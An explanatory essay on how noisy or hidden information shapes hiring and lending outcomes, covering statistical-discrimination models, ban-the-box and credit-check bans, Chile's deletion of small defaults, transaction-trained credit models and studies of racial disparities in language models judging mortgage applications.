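Suppose a good job pays $10,000 more than a routine one, and the cost of training is spread evenly across people from nothing to $10,000. On a test, 40% of skilled workers clearly pass and the other 60% get an unclear result, while 70% of unskilled workers clearly fail and the other 30% get an unclear result. An employer loses twice as much by putting an unskilled worker in the good job as it gains by putting a skilled one there.

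The employer's policy on unclear results affects how many people train, and either policy is right for the group that results. If the employer accepts unclear results, a skilled person is certain of the job and an unskilled person has a 30% chance. Training is then worth $7,000, so 70% train. Of every 100 people, 42 skilled and 9 unskilled get unclear results, and the employer is right to accept them. If the employer rejects unclear results, training gives only a 40% chance of the job, so 40% train. Unclear results then go to 24 skilled and 18 unskilled people, and the employer is right to reject them.

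An individual can't change how the employer treats an unclear result by training, because the employer judges it by how many others in the group have trained. The table shows the effect of improving the test when the employer initially rejects unclear results.

| Unclear results among the skilled | Unclear results among the unskilled | Share who train | Should the employer keep rejecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
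| 60% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| 55% | 27.5% | 45% | Yes |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | No |

A slightly better test leads a few more people to train, but the trap remains. A much better test leads enough people to train that the employer changes its policy, which removes the trap.

Some traps persist however much the test improves, unless it becomes certain. In Coate and Loury's general model, even the best test result may leave some doubt about whether a person is skilled. If nobody in a group trains, the employer is right to ignore good results, and then nobody has a reason to train. This trap can be broken if a few people would train whatever the reward and the test is good enough. If the best result is 100 times as common among the skilled as among the unskilled, and the losses are as above, the employer should start hiring on it once about 2% of the group are skilled.

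Noise alone can also reduce investment, even without a trap. In Lundberg and Startz's 1983 model, people choose how much to invest before an employer sees a noisy signal of their productivity. Fang and Moro show that investment is proportional to the weight the employer puts on the signal. With the weights from the earlier example, people in the noisy group invest 0.5 units for every 0.8 invested by people in the precise group. They end up less productive and earn less on average, even though both groups started with the same ability. Any reduction in noise helps, however small, because there is no threshold to cross.

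However, this result depends on the new data being about something people can change. Suppose an employer learns to predict half the variation in ability from parents' income. It then has less to learn from the signal, so the weight it gives the signal in the precise group falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The employer's predictions improve, but people have less reason to invest.

In Coate and Loury's model, one group can escape the trap without making the other worse off. Andrea Moro and Peter Norman's later model makes wages depend on the total number of skilled workers. When more people in one group train, skilled workers become less scarce and the other group's reward for training falls, so the favoured group can benefit from the other's disadvantage. Hiring quotas might move a group out of a trap, but Fang and Moro report that in most models the unequal outcome remains possible even when employers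 meet the quota.

The same thing can happen when software makes the decisions. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to an algorithm that an institution keeps updating as people decide whether to invest. Retraining on fresh data doesn't necessarily help, because in a trap the low opinion of the group is accurate. This also makes traps hard to detect, since an employer's records would look much the same if the groups had differed from the start.

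### Why sharing data may not stay voluntary

Under open banking, customers can let other companies read their bank records. Many such schemes require consent, but consent is less voluntary when a lender draws conclusions from a refusal.

Suppose a lender has five borrowers with default risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If none of them can share records, the lender treats each as a 6% risk. Now suppose they can share, but each minds the effort and lost privacy as much as 1.5 points of added risk. The 2% and 4% borrowers share, which raises the average risk of the others to 8%. That makes sharing worthwhile for the 6% borrower, and the average risk of the remaining two rises to 9%. The 8% borrower doesn't share, because for her it would be as bad as being treated as a 9.5% risk.

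| True risk | Treated as, with no sharing | Shares? | Treated as, including the cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | Yes | 3.5% |
| 4% | 6% | Yes | 5.5% |
| 6% | 6% | Yes | 7.5% |
| 8% | 6% | No | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | No | 9% |

The 6% borrower chooses to share her data, yet she is worse off than if nobody could share. If sharing were free, the 8% borrower would share too, and the lender could then identify the 10% borrower as reliably from his refusal to share as from his bank records.

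Some people don't share their data for reasons unrelated to risk, such as having no bank account. Suppose the example also includes five borrowers with the same spread of risks who can't share. Only the 2% and 4% borrowers among the original five now share, because not sharing is a weaker sign of high risk. The lender treats everyone else as a 6.75% risk, including a person with no bank account whose true risk is 2%.

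*FinTech Lending and Cashless Payments* (Ghosh, Vallee and Zeng, 2021) models this process with firms that choose between cash and cashless payments, which leave records that a lender can check. Once good firms go cashless, the lender assumes that firms using cash are bad, so mid-quality firms go cashless to avoid looking like the worst. If going cashless costs little enough, every firm does it. In the model, precise records also reduce the lender's risk, so it can offer better terms to firms of every quality.

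They then studied a leading Indian online lender to small businesses, which accepted about a quarter of its applicants. Among otherwise similar firms, those whose share of cashless payments was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points more likely to get a loan. Those that got one paid 0.36 points less interest and borrowed 19% more. The effect was stronger for payments that identified the other party, such as internet transfers, and for firms of better quality. Firms with more cashless payments also defaulted less.

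Well-run firms might simply prefer cashless payments, so Ghosh and colleagues used a natural experiment. In 2016 India abruptly withdrew most of its banknotes, and some bank branches distributed the new ones. Firms that banked at those branches could get cash more easily and used fewer cashless payments afterwards. Comparing them with other firms in the same district supported the conclusion that cashless payments themselves raise the chance of a loan.

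This is good evidence that lenders reward records they can check, but not that they penalise applicants who refuse to share them. Every applicant in the data had agreed to share bank statements, so the lender never had to interpret a refusal. The reward that would start the model's chain of pressure to share data is real, but the rest of the chain remains a prediction.

Sharing data can still help borrowers by making lenders compete. In the earlier pricing example, Bea, the safe borrower, paid much less when both lenders could predict her risk well than when only one could. If only her bank can, she can use open banking to share her records with a second lender. The gain could disappear if the second lender used those records so much better than the bank that it became the only well-informed lender. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by He, Huang and Zhou on this competition between banks and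 new lenders.

### When applicants learn what counts

People who know what a lender or employer looks for can respond by improving their finances or skills, or by improving only the data used to judge them. Paying bills on time to raise a credit score helps the lender somewhat, but switching to an email provider that reliable borrowers use doesn't. If enough people switched, the provider would no longer predict repayment. Payment records are harder to fake because they are a by-product of running a business.

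A signal can be useful even if people produce it deliberately, as long as good candidates can produce it more easily than bad ones. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, before and after AI could write them. Before, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Once AI writing spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish the job.

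They estimated that the correlation between tailoring and ability had been 0.55, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.3 on the signal in the noise formula. They then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. Workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, while average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose work when employers have little to compare except price.

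In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site after April 2023, when it gave subscribers on certain plans a tool that writes applications. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The tool helped weaker writers most, and the correlation between a tailored application and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for applications written without the tool, so people who did their own writing lost some of the benefit of tailoring. The drop was larger among experienced employers.

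Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch, which seems milder than the simulated effect. The two results are compatible because the simulation removed the signal entirely, whereas the real signal kept about half its value. Total hiring can also stay the same even if different people get the jobs.

Employers relied instead on the site's reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs there. The correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. This favours established workers, since newcomers have no past jobs on the site. It may not help employers much either, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else an employer could see about a coder, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

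## What happened when information was taken away

On Freelancer.com, a useful signal lost its value because software made it easy to imitate. Lawmakers have removed other signals on purpose, by stopping employers from asking about criminal records and credit histories and by ordering credit bureaus to hide old defaults. These laws test the theory of noisy signals. If better data help reliable people in groups that look risky, removing data should hurt them and help people in the same groups who have bad records.

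### The box on the job application

Many American employers ask applicants to tick a box if they have a criminal conviction, and some discard every form with a tick. "Ban-the-box" laws make employers wait before asking. New Jersey employers can check after the first interview, and New York City employers after making a conditional job offer. By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had adopted some version of the rule (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*).

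Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because Black Americans are about four times as likely as others to have a felony conviction. They reasoned that an employer who had already met an applicant would find it harder to reject him over his criminal record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious men for entry-level jobs, mostly at chain shops and restaurants. They sent them before and after the New Jersey and New York City laws took effect in 2015. Each pair of applicants had one distinctly Black name and one distinctly white name, and the researchers randomly gave half of the applicants a felony conviction. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL,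 includes callback rates at the employers that had to remove the criminal-record question.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the law didn't change their forms. Agan and Starr used these employers as a comparison group to account for any general change in how employers treated Black and white applicants over the same months.

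White men with convictions got many more callbacks once employers could not see their records, while Black men with convictions gained much less. Among men without convictions, only Black men lost callbacks. Employers seem to have assumed that white applicants probably had no record and Black applicants probably did.

A rough calculation suggests that those assumptions exaggerated the racial difference in conviction rates. Before the laws, employers who asked about convictions called back 13.4% of applicants without one and 8.2% of those with one. The calculation assumes that callbacks fall in proportion to the chance that an applicant has a conviction. Agan and Starr's 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of others have a felony conviction. If employers believed those figures, removing the box would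 add about 1 point to the racial gap in callbacks. The gap grew by 3.6 points, which would require employers to believe that the two conviction rates differed by about 69 percentage points. However, an employer with plenty of applicants may reject anyone who looks slightly riskier, in which case accurate beliefs could also produce a large gap.

Some of the invented applicants had a high-school equivalency certificate, the GED, instead of a diploma. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, so an employer carefully estimating who had a record would have relied on it first. But employers called back applicants with GEDs and applicants with diplomas at the same rate. Agan and Starr conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates.

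The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, replied in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* that the fault lies with employers who profile by race, not with the laws. Federal law already forbids employers to treat Black applicants as more likely to be criminals, even where the averages support it. Agan and Starr agree, but point out that this prohibition is very hard to enforce. J-PAL suggests that employers could also hide names, though nobody had tested how that would work alongside these laws in the US.

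### Did the laws cost Black men jobs?

Studies that use invented applicants can measure callbacks but not employment. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied employment using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They compared changes in employment in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes in places that had not.

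Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. Among similar Hispanic men it fell by 2.3 points, though that estimate is less certain, and among white men it hardly changed. Older Black men without college degrees were more likely to work after the laws. That suggests employers were avoiding people they thought had recently left prison, since employers who disliked Black workers in general would have avoided the older men too.

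The effect was larger when national unemployment was high, and there was no significant effect on Black men in the South, where they make up more of the workforce. An employer with few applicants, or mostly Black applicants, would struggle to fill its jobs if it rejected Black applicants as a group. This fits the noise formula, in which losing a signal hurts a group when employers are choosy and helps it when they are not.

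The size of the effect is puzzling because most of the laws in force by 2014 covered only public employers. Only 13% of the jurisdictions with data had extended them to government contractors or private firms. Doleac and Hansen argue that public campaigns pushed private firms to follow, and note that Walmart and Target dropped the question voluntarily.

Kaestner and Wang found nearly the same fall in employment for the same years, then divided the laws by the employers they covered. The fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state workers. Where such laws existed, employment of young Black men fell by around 10 percentage points, although only about 2% of the men worked for a state. The fall was close to zero in places with many state workers, where the laws should have mattered most. Kaestner and Wang suspect the early result is a statistical accident.

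They also extended the data to 2019, when about a quarter of young men without degrees lived under a law covering private employers.

| Period | Change in employment of young Black men after a law |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2014 | down 3 to 4 points |
| 2014 to 2019 | up 2 to 3 points |
| 2004 to 2019 | down 2 points |

Only the first estimate is distinguishable from zero, and only marginally. The reversal could reflect lower unemployment in the later years, as Doleac and Hansen's results would suggest, or chance. Kaestner and Wang concede that their study could miss a small effect. They found no consistent benefit for young Black men either.

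In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) checked the original study and corrected errors in its list of laws. After these corrections, the fall in employment still appeared in the Current Population Survey, but not in the much larger American Community Survey. The difference between the two surveys was too large to attribute to chance, and Burton and Wasser could not explain it by the kinds of people in each survey or by how the surveys weight their answers. The larger survey was more likely to detect a fall of this size, so the absence of one there is good reason to doubt that the laws reduced Black employment across the country.

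### Why the studies disagree

In 2013, Seattle barred public and private employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring, but this did not measurably help people with convictions find work. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) linked earnings to court records for about 300,000 people in Washington State. People earned about 30% less three years after a first conviction than three years before it. Although Seattle enforced its rule, people released from prison to the Seattle area were no more likely to find work afterwards than people released elsewhere. The estimates were precise enough to detect a change of one percentage point.

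Rose suggests that many employers run the background check later and reject the same people. People with convictions may also avoid employers who would turn them down. After a first conviction, many of the workers he studied moved from retail and health care to food service and waste management.

Agan and Starr gave half the fictitious applicants at each store a felony conviction, but real people with convictions may rarely apply there. If employers overestimate how many do, they will reject Black applicants without convictions to avoid people who weren't applying. The law then hurts these applicants without helping people with convictions, which would reconcile much of the evidence. Agan and Starr measured callbacks at the employers who changed their forms, so they could detect a reaction that is hard to see in the employment of a whole city.

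Callback rates probably overstate the harm as well. Rose points out that average callback rates for Black and white applicants rose slightly across all employers in the experiment, including those whose forms had never asked about criminal records.

Weak enforcement also limits what the laws can do. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2016 survey of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul in which 21% still had the question on their forms and another 23% had replaced it with a statement that they required a background check.

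Employers' motives may vary too. Terry-Ann Craigie found that ban-the-box laws made young adults with convictions four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job. She suggests that public agencies worry less than private firms about their image, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*. Osborne Jackson and Bo Zhao found that employment of people with records in Massachusetts fell by about 2.4 percentage points after a similar law, but Rose notes that the gap between people with records and the comparison group seemed to be widening before the law took effect.

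The studies give strong evidence that some employers turned to race when they could no longer ask about criminal records on job applications, and weak evidence that this lowered Black employment overall.

### Credit reports in hiring

Employers also use credit reports to screen applicants, and by 2022 eleven states had restricted the practice. Supporters expected Black job-seekers to benefit, because their credit scores are lower on average.

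Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on pre-employment credit checks lowered the chance that a Black job-seeker found work by 3 percentage points, and that involuntary job losses rose. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, they estimated the fall in job-finding at roughly 7% to 16%. They used the Current Population Survey and state unemployment-insurance records to compare places, periods and jobs that the bans covered with those they did not.

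Bartik and Nelson argue that the harm from banning a signal depends on how precise it is relative to the other signals an employer has. This would explain why losing credit information hurt minority applicants even though Blattner and Nelson find that credit scores are noisier for them.

In an invented example using the noise formula, an employer has an interview and a credit report for each applicant. Applicant quality has the same spread in groups A and B. For group B, the report is twice as noisy as it is for group A, but the interview is four times as noisy.

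| | Interview noise | Credit report noise | Accepted with both | Accepted with interview only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Group B | 1 | 1 | 27.0% | 24.0% |

With a requirement of 0.5, group B loses 3 points and group A loses less than 1. The employer could already judge group A well from the interview, so it hardly needed the report for that group.

The bans did help people whose credit reports were bad. Using a national survey, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison found that the bans raised the rate at which unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses found jobs by about 28%. These people also stayed in their new jobs longer. Among other job-seekers the change was small, and the researchers could not rule out some harm. These findings are compatible with Bartik and Nelson's result, because the bans could help Black job-seekers in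 financial distress and still hurt Black job-seekers as a group.

Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* compares neighbourhoods by average credit score. After a ban on employer credit checks, employment rose in neighbourhoods averaging below 620 and fell, relative to other places, in those averaging between 630 and 650. People just above the bottom lost the small advantage their slightly better credit reports had given them.

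They also studied 74 million online job advertisements and found that employers began asking for more education and experience. According to the Boston Fed's summary of the study, the changes left workers under 22 and Black workers relatively worse off. Young applicants have had little time to gain experience, so asking for it in place of a credit report works against them even if their credit was never a problem.

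The bans may also have reduced job openings. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortes, Glover and Tasci, 2022) estimates that advertised vacancies fell by 5.5% in occupations that the laws covered, compared with exempt occupations in the same counties and with the same occupations nationally. The fall was larger in counties with many subprime borrowers. Some employers may recruit less when they can't tell whom to avoid. But hiring may not have fallen as much as vacancies, because firms that stop advertising may fill jobs through people they know.

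### Drug tests and job tests

Employers have sometimes gained information, such as drug test results, that critics expected to hurt Black applicants. Suppose an employer correctly believes that 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants use drugs, and refuses anyone whose chance of using them exceeds 15%. Without a test, it refuses every Black applicant, including the 80% who don't use drugs. With a perfect test, it would reject Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants, but the share of Black applicants it accepts would rise from zero to 80%.

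Abigail Wozniak's 2015 study used differences in when states encouraged or discouraged drug testing to estimate its effect on Black employment. According to Doleac and Hansen's summary, testing raised Black employment in industries that test by 7% to 30%, with the largest effects among low-skilled Black men. Part of the increase could be workers moving from other industries. Critics of testing had expected it to reduce Black employment.

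David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) studied a national firm that introduced personality tests for job applicants. Minority applicants tend to score lower on such tests, so critics expected the firm to hire fewer of them. But the firm's racial mix did not change, and the workers it hired were more productive.

A test reduces a group's hiring only if the group's results are worse than managers had assumed. At this firm, the results were apparently about what managers had expected. The test may also have changed which minority applicants were hired, even though the racial mix stayed the same, since it presumably favoured the stronger candidates within each group. One firm is weak evidence about employers in general, and minority hiring could fall at a firm whose managers had started with more favourable beliefs about minority applicants.

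### Chile hides 2.8 million defaults

The clearest measurement of who is harmed by hiding information comes from lending. In February 2012, Chile's congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Banks could still see defaults on loans from any bank, but could no longer see most small defaults on department-store cards or bounced checks. As a result, they could not distinguish people whose only defaults were hidden from people with none.

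Suppose 100 applicants have identical bank records. Twenty of them have defaulted on a store card and have a 20% risk of defaulting again, while the other 80 have a 5% risk. By the break-even formula used for Ana's loan, the lender charges the first group 20% and the second 7.4%. If the lender can no longer see the store-card defaults, it charges everyone 9.6%, based on their average risk of 8%. This cuts the rate for the 20 by more than half and raises it by about two points for the 80, who have no store-card defaults. If the lender refuses anyone above a 7% risk, it now refuses all 100 applicants instead of only the 20.

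Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, measured the shift using records of every bank borrower in Chile, along with the deleted data. They trained a random forest to predict the cost of lending to each person, once with the deleted records and once without. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the deletion should have changed a bank's estimate of that cost. They then compared people whose predicted cost rose or fell with people whose predicted cost hardly changed, both before and after the law.

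| Borrowers | Change in predicted cost | Average borrowing before | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost fell | −29% | 141,000 pesos | +11.8% |
| Predicted cost rose | +22% | 215,000 pesos | −6.4% |

The average winner borrowed about 16,600 pesos more, and the average loser about 13,800 pesos less. But predicted costs rose for 61% of people, so the losers outnumbered the winners and total borrowing in the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months.

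Predicted costs rose most for people who had never defaulted but were poorer, borrowed small amounts and didn't own homes. In the data the bank could still see, they resembled the people whose defaults were hidden. A wealthier customer with a long bank record was not confused with the defaulters, because that record already distinguished her from them. Total borrowing by lower-income people fell by 4.2%, more than the average.

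Liberman and colleagues conclude that the deletion made borrowers worse off overall. They could not see interest rates and had to assume how banks set them, but the conclusion held for a wide range of possible profit margins. It leaves out the insurance that erasing old defaults gives people who might later fall ill or lose a job. The Chilean law erased defaults only once, and within three years nearly as many people were in the default registry as before.

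### Who gains and who loses

| Hidden signal | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions on application forms | Mostly white applicants with convictions | Black applicants without convictions |
| Credit reports in hiring | People in financial distress, and neighbourhoods with the lowest scores | Black job-seekers on average, and neighbourhoods with slightly higher scores |
| Small defaults in Chile | Poorer people with defaults and short borrowing histories | Poorer people without defaults |

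In each case, the people who lost out were mostly those with good records who looked like the people with bad ones. Better-off people with good records lost little, because decision-makers had other ways to recognise them. A law that hides a bad mark therefore tends to shift opportunities among disadvantaged people much more than from advantaged people to disadvantaged people.

Decision-makers who lose information fall back on the average of everyone who looks the same on the information that remains. That is a racial average only if they use race. The Chilean deletion affected people according to their income and borrowing history. Employers who lost credit reports turned partly to education and experience, which are still facts about the individual. But the employers in Agan and Starr's study turned to race and ignored a better clue that they could still see.

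Whether a group loses overall depends on what decision-makers believe about it. In the experiment, employers called back 13.4% of applicants without a conviction and 8.2% of those with one. At those rates, if 25% of a group have convictions, an employer who knows this share but can't see individual records would call back 12.1% of the group.

| | With convictions | Without convictions | Whole group |
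|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sees records | 8.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Records hidden, employer believes 25% have convictions | 12.1% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Records hidden, employer believes 60% have convictions | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |

When employers' beliefs are accurate, the law shifts callbacks from people without convictions to people with them, and the group as a whole neither gains nor loses. Someone who thinks employers punish old convictions too harshly could reasonably welcome that. When employers' beliefs are exaggerated, the shift is smaller and the group loses callbacks overall. The example assumes that callbacks change in proportion to risk, so it leaves out the effect of a strict or lenient cutoff.

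### How an automated system would react

None of these studies compares an automated hiring system before and after a ban, but they offer some guidance.

Hiding a record helps people when the system applies a fixed rule to that record alone. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record*, studied people whose old criminal records became invisible to background checks. Their summary in NBER's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects* (2024) covers Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the San Antonio area of Texas. On average, people did no better in ordinary jobs after their records were hidden, perhaps because a charge had already left gaps in their work histories. But more of them began working through gig platforms such as Uber, which often check criminal records but not past employment. The increase was small, about 0.4 percentage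 points after two years.

A model trained on many variables is different, because it can learn to use those that remain. At first it may be more generous than a human employer. Suppose the lender in the Chilean example relies on a model that learned, before the law, that people without visible defaults have a 5% risk. After the law, it would offer all 100 applicants loans at 7.4%, because it would not account for why so many records suddenly looked clean. The lender would lose about $20 on each $1,000 loan. Once it retrained the model on the new repayments, the predicted risk for everyone would rise to 8%, and the 80 reliable people would pay more to cover the other 20.

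Such a model would probably treat Black applicants without convictions better than the employers in Agan and Starr's study did, if the law keeps race and names out of its inputs and it learns from actual outcomes. Its predictions would not depend on an exaggerated impression of racial differences, and it would give a GED the weight that employers failed to give it. It would still lower the scores of people with a GED who had never broken the law, and if Black applicants were more likely to have one, this would affect them more. A model that learned from employers' past callbacks would be worse, because it would treat employers' mistaken guesses as facts and reproduce them through whatever variables stood in for race.

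Removing group data from a model also moves costs onto particular people. When Liberman and colleagues simulated a ban on using gender to predict lending costs in Chile, predicted costs rose disproportionately for women.

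## AI systems that build profiles of their users

A lender that retrains its model on new repayments finds out where the old model was wrong. AI systems now build profiles from much longer records than a credit report, and only some of them get this kind of correction. Lenders train transaction models on every payment a customer makes, and most of the lending results apply to these models because they are still used for lending. Researchers have also asked general language models, the technology behind chatbots, to judge loan applications, but fewer of the results apply to models that have never learned from repayments. Assistants such as ChatGPT can remember what a user tells them across conversations and adjust their answers to her. Even fewer of the results apply to these assistants, because their makers may never find out whether an adjusted answer was better.

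### Models trained on raw transactions

Conventional credit models use summaries of a customer's finances. A lender might reduce a year of bank activity to average income, how much that income fluctuates, how often the customer overdraws and what she has left after essential spending, as International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes. People choose these summaries, and the model never receives anything the summaries leave out. Newer models process the individual events in order and learn which patterns come before a default. They use transformers, the same kind of neural network as chatbots.

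Affirm, an American company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, began using such a model at US checkouts in September 2026. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). Affirm already based its decisions on credit-bureau data, the customer's repayment record with the company and details such as the size of the purchase. In January 2026, it had announced that it was adding account balances and cash-flow trends (Affirm, 2026).

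PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) describes two people who have missed the same number of payments. One had a bad year and has paid on time since, while the other has just started missing payments on several accounts. A lender that only counts missed payments usually refuses both. Affirm built its model to tell them apart and has used it to approve people its older models declined, including some with no FICO score.

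As with other kinds of data, whether anyone is worse off depends on the lender's approval cutoff. If the lender was refusing both kinds of shopper, the new model can only lead it to approve more of them. If it was approving both, the model adds no new borrowers and may lead the lender to refuse shoppers whose finances are getting worse, some of whom would have repaid.

To find out which groups gained from the new model, Affirm would have to run the old and new models on the same applicants and compare approvals by race, sex and age. Affirm describes its customers' demographics in a submission about the industry, but these also depend on who shops at the stores that offer Affirm, so they don't show which groups gained. Black borrowers may have the most to gain or lose. Bakker and colleagues found that they miss more payments early in life, so a model that detects recovery could help many of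 them, and one that detects the start of trouble could count against many others.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has published more detail about its model in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025). The team turned the amount, date and description of each transaction into a short code, so the model could take in roughly 150 transactions at once, compared with 37 written out as text. They first trained it to predict what came next in customers' histories, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. Then they combined it with 291 conventional variables, including credit-bureau scores, and trained it to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

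The new model's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of Nubank's existing model, equivalent to an increase from 0.80 to 0.81. That is about three times the improvement the bank usually gets from a successful new model. The bank now uses it for every customer in one of its markets, more than 100 million people. The new model added no new source of data, so the improvement came from a more flexible model making better predictions from the same records.

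In one test at Nubank, a model that used two of the bank's three sources of transactions ranked customers better than one that used all three. The model can take in only so many transactions at a time, and less useful ones took the place of more useful ones. A model with only the raw transactions did worse than one with only the conventional variables, and a model with both did better than either.

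Nubank's gain came from its model's flexibility, so Fuster and colleagues' mortgage results are a reasonable guide to the effects. The model probably spreads predictions further apart around the same average, making some customers look riskier than before. Braithwaite and colleagues don't report how predictions or credit limits changed by sex, race or age. Their stated aim was to reduce defaults, whereas the reports about Affirm emphasise new approvals. The same technique can reduce defaults or increase approvals, depending on where the lender sets its cutoff.

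Revolut, a digital bank based in London, has used a wider range of data. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers in 111 countries, including payments, trades, movements around the bank's app and messages to customers. The researchers trained the model by hiding parts of each customer's history and having it fill in the gaps, then adapted it to six tasks. On past records, the largest version predicted default within a customer's first 12 months with an AUC 12.4% higher than that of a model built specifically for credit scoring.

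Revolut did not publish the AUCs, which it considers commercially sensitive. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the older model's was at most 0.89. If it was 0.60, the new model's is 0.67, and if it was 0.80, the new model's is 0.90. The second would be a much greater achievement, because a poor model is much easier to improve. The smallest version gained only 6.2% from the same records, so about half of the improvement came from making the model larger.

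The results are for customers as a whole, but the method suggests that new customers might benefit least. Ostroukhov and colleagues left out customers with no recorded events, and facts about the account, such as its age and plan, raised the smallest version's AUC by 4.9%. Someone who has just joined the bank could therefore have the same problem as someone with little credit history. Similarly, the model in Mexico ranked people less accurately if they had rarely used the delivery app.

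Revolut also adapted the model to tasks unrelated to risk. It predicts which customers will be profitable and which products they will take up. It also predicts which people who abandoned a loan application will open a message inviting them back, and the researchers used it to choose which message to send. If a message brings someone back, that doesn't show the loan is good for her. A bank with such a profile could also estimate how much she would be willing to pay, and this kind of data can raise a lender's profit without helping borrowers.

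Other companies are building similar systems. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model for business lending, lists Visa and the fraud-detection company Featurespace among the companies that have trained models on consumers' transactions.

These models may make refusals harder to challenge. An applicant can check whether a lender has miscounted her overdrafts, but she can't check an unnamed pattern that a model has found across 150 transactions. Nubank found that it could drop 90% of the hand-made transaction variables that overlapped with its new model without losing accuracy, and those were the variables a person could most easily have checked. International Banker argues that applicants need to be able to see why a model refused them and contest the decision, because a model that uses new data can still make mistakes.

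### What spending reveals about the spender

Bank records contain a good deal of information about customers' sex and age. In *LATTE* (2025), a model trained on bank clients' transactions predicted their sex with an AUC of 0.900 and put 66.5% of them in the right age group. A much simpler method did nearly as well, with 0.877 and 62.9%. Researchers now routinely test models on such predictions. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) uses a private dataset on millions of bank customers to test how well a model predicts age group, sex and a financial outcome one year ahead.

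Fuster and colleagues' random forest had an AUC of only 0.753 when it predicted from mortgage files whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. Sex and race are different traits, so the two figures don't show that one is easier to guess than the other. But they do suggest caution about Fuster and colleagues' reassuring conclusion that most of the change in mortgage prices came from flexibility and little of it from triangulation. A mortgage file contains far fewer clues than years of purchases do, so triangulation could matter more in models trained on transactions.

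A model that could infer someone's sex won't necessarily do so when its task is to predict default. It will use clues to sex only if sex still helps predict default after accounting for everything else in the records. In the earlier renting example, members of group B were riskier because they had fewer relatives who could help in an emergency, and the shopping records only helped the model predict who belonged to group B.

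But a transaction history might also include transfers from relatives. If those transfers explained all of the extra risk, the shopping record would no longer improve the model's predictions, and the model would stop giving renting too much weight. A member of group B with helpful relatives would then get the same prediction as a similar member of group A. Long records therefore contain both better proxies for group membership and better measures of the factors it was a proxy for, and we can't tell in advance which will have more effect.

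Lenders could measure this by adding sex or race to the model and seeing whose predictions change. When Coots and colleagues did so, the AUC barely changed, but estimated approvals of Black applicants fell. So the overall AUC gains at Nubank and Revolut aren't much evidence of how their models treat any particular group.

### Language models as loan officers

A general language model learned from an enormous amount of text, including what people have written about race, sex and money, rather than from a lender's repayment records. If a lender asks it whether to approve an application, it may behave more like the employers in Agan and Starr's experiment, who relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences, than like a credit score.

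Researchers test for this much as Agan and Starr did. They give a model the same application twice and change only a cue about the applicant's group, so any difference in the answers must come from the cue or from chance. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, did this with real mortgage applications, either stating the applicant's race or hinting at it with a name and location. Several generations of language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.

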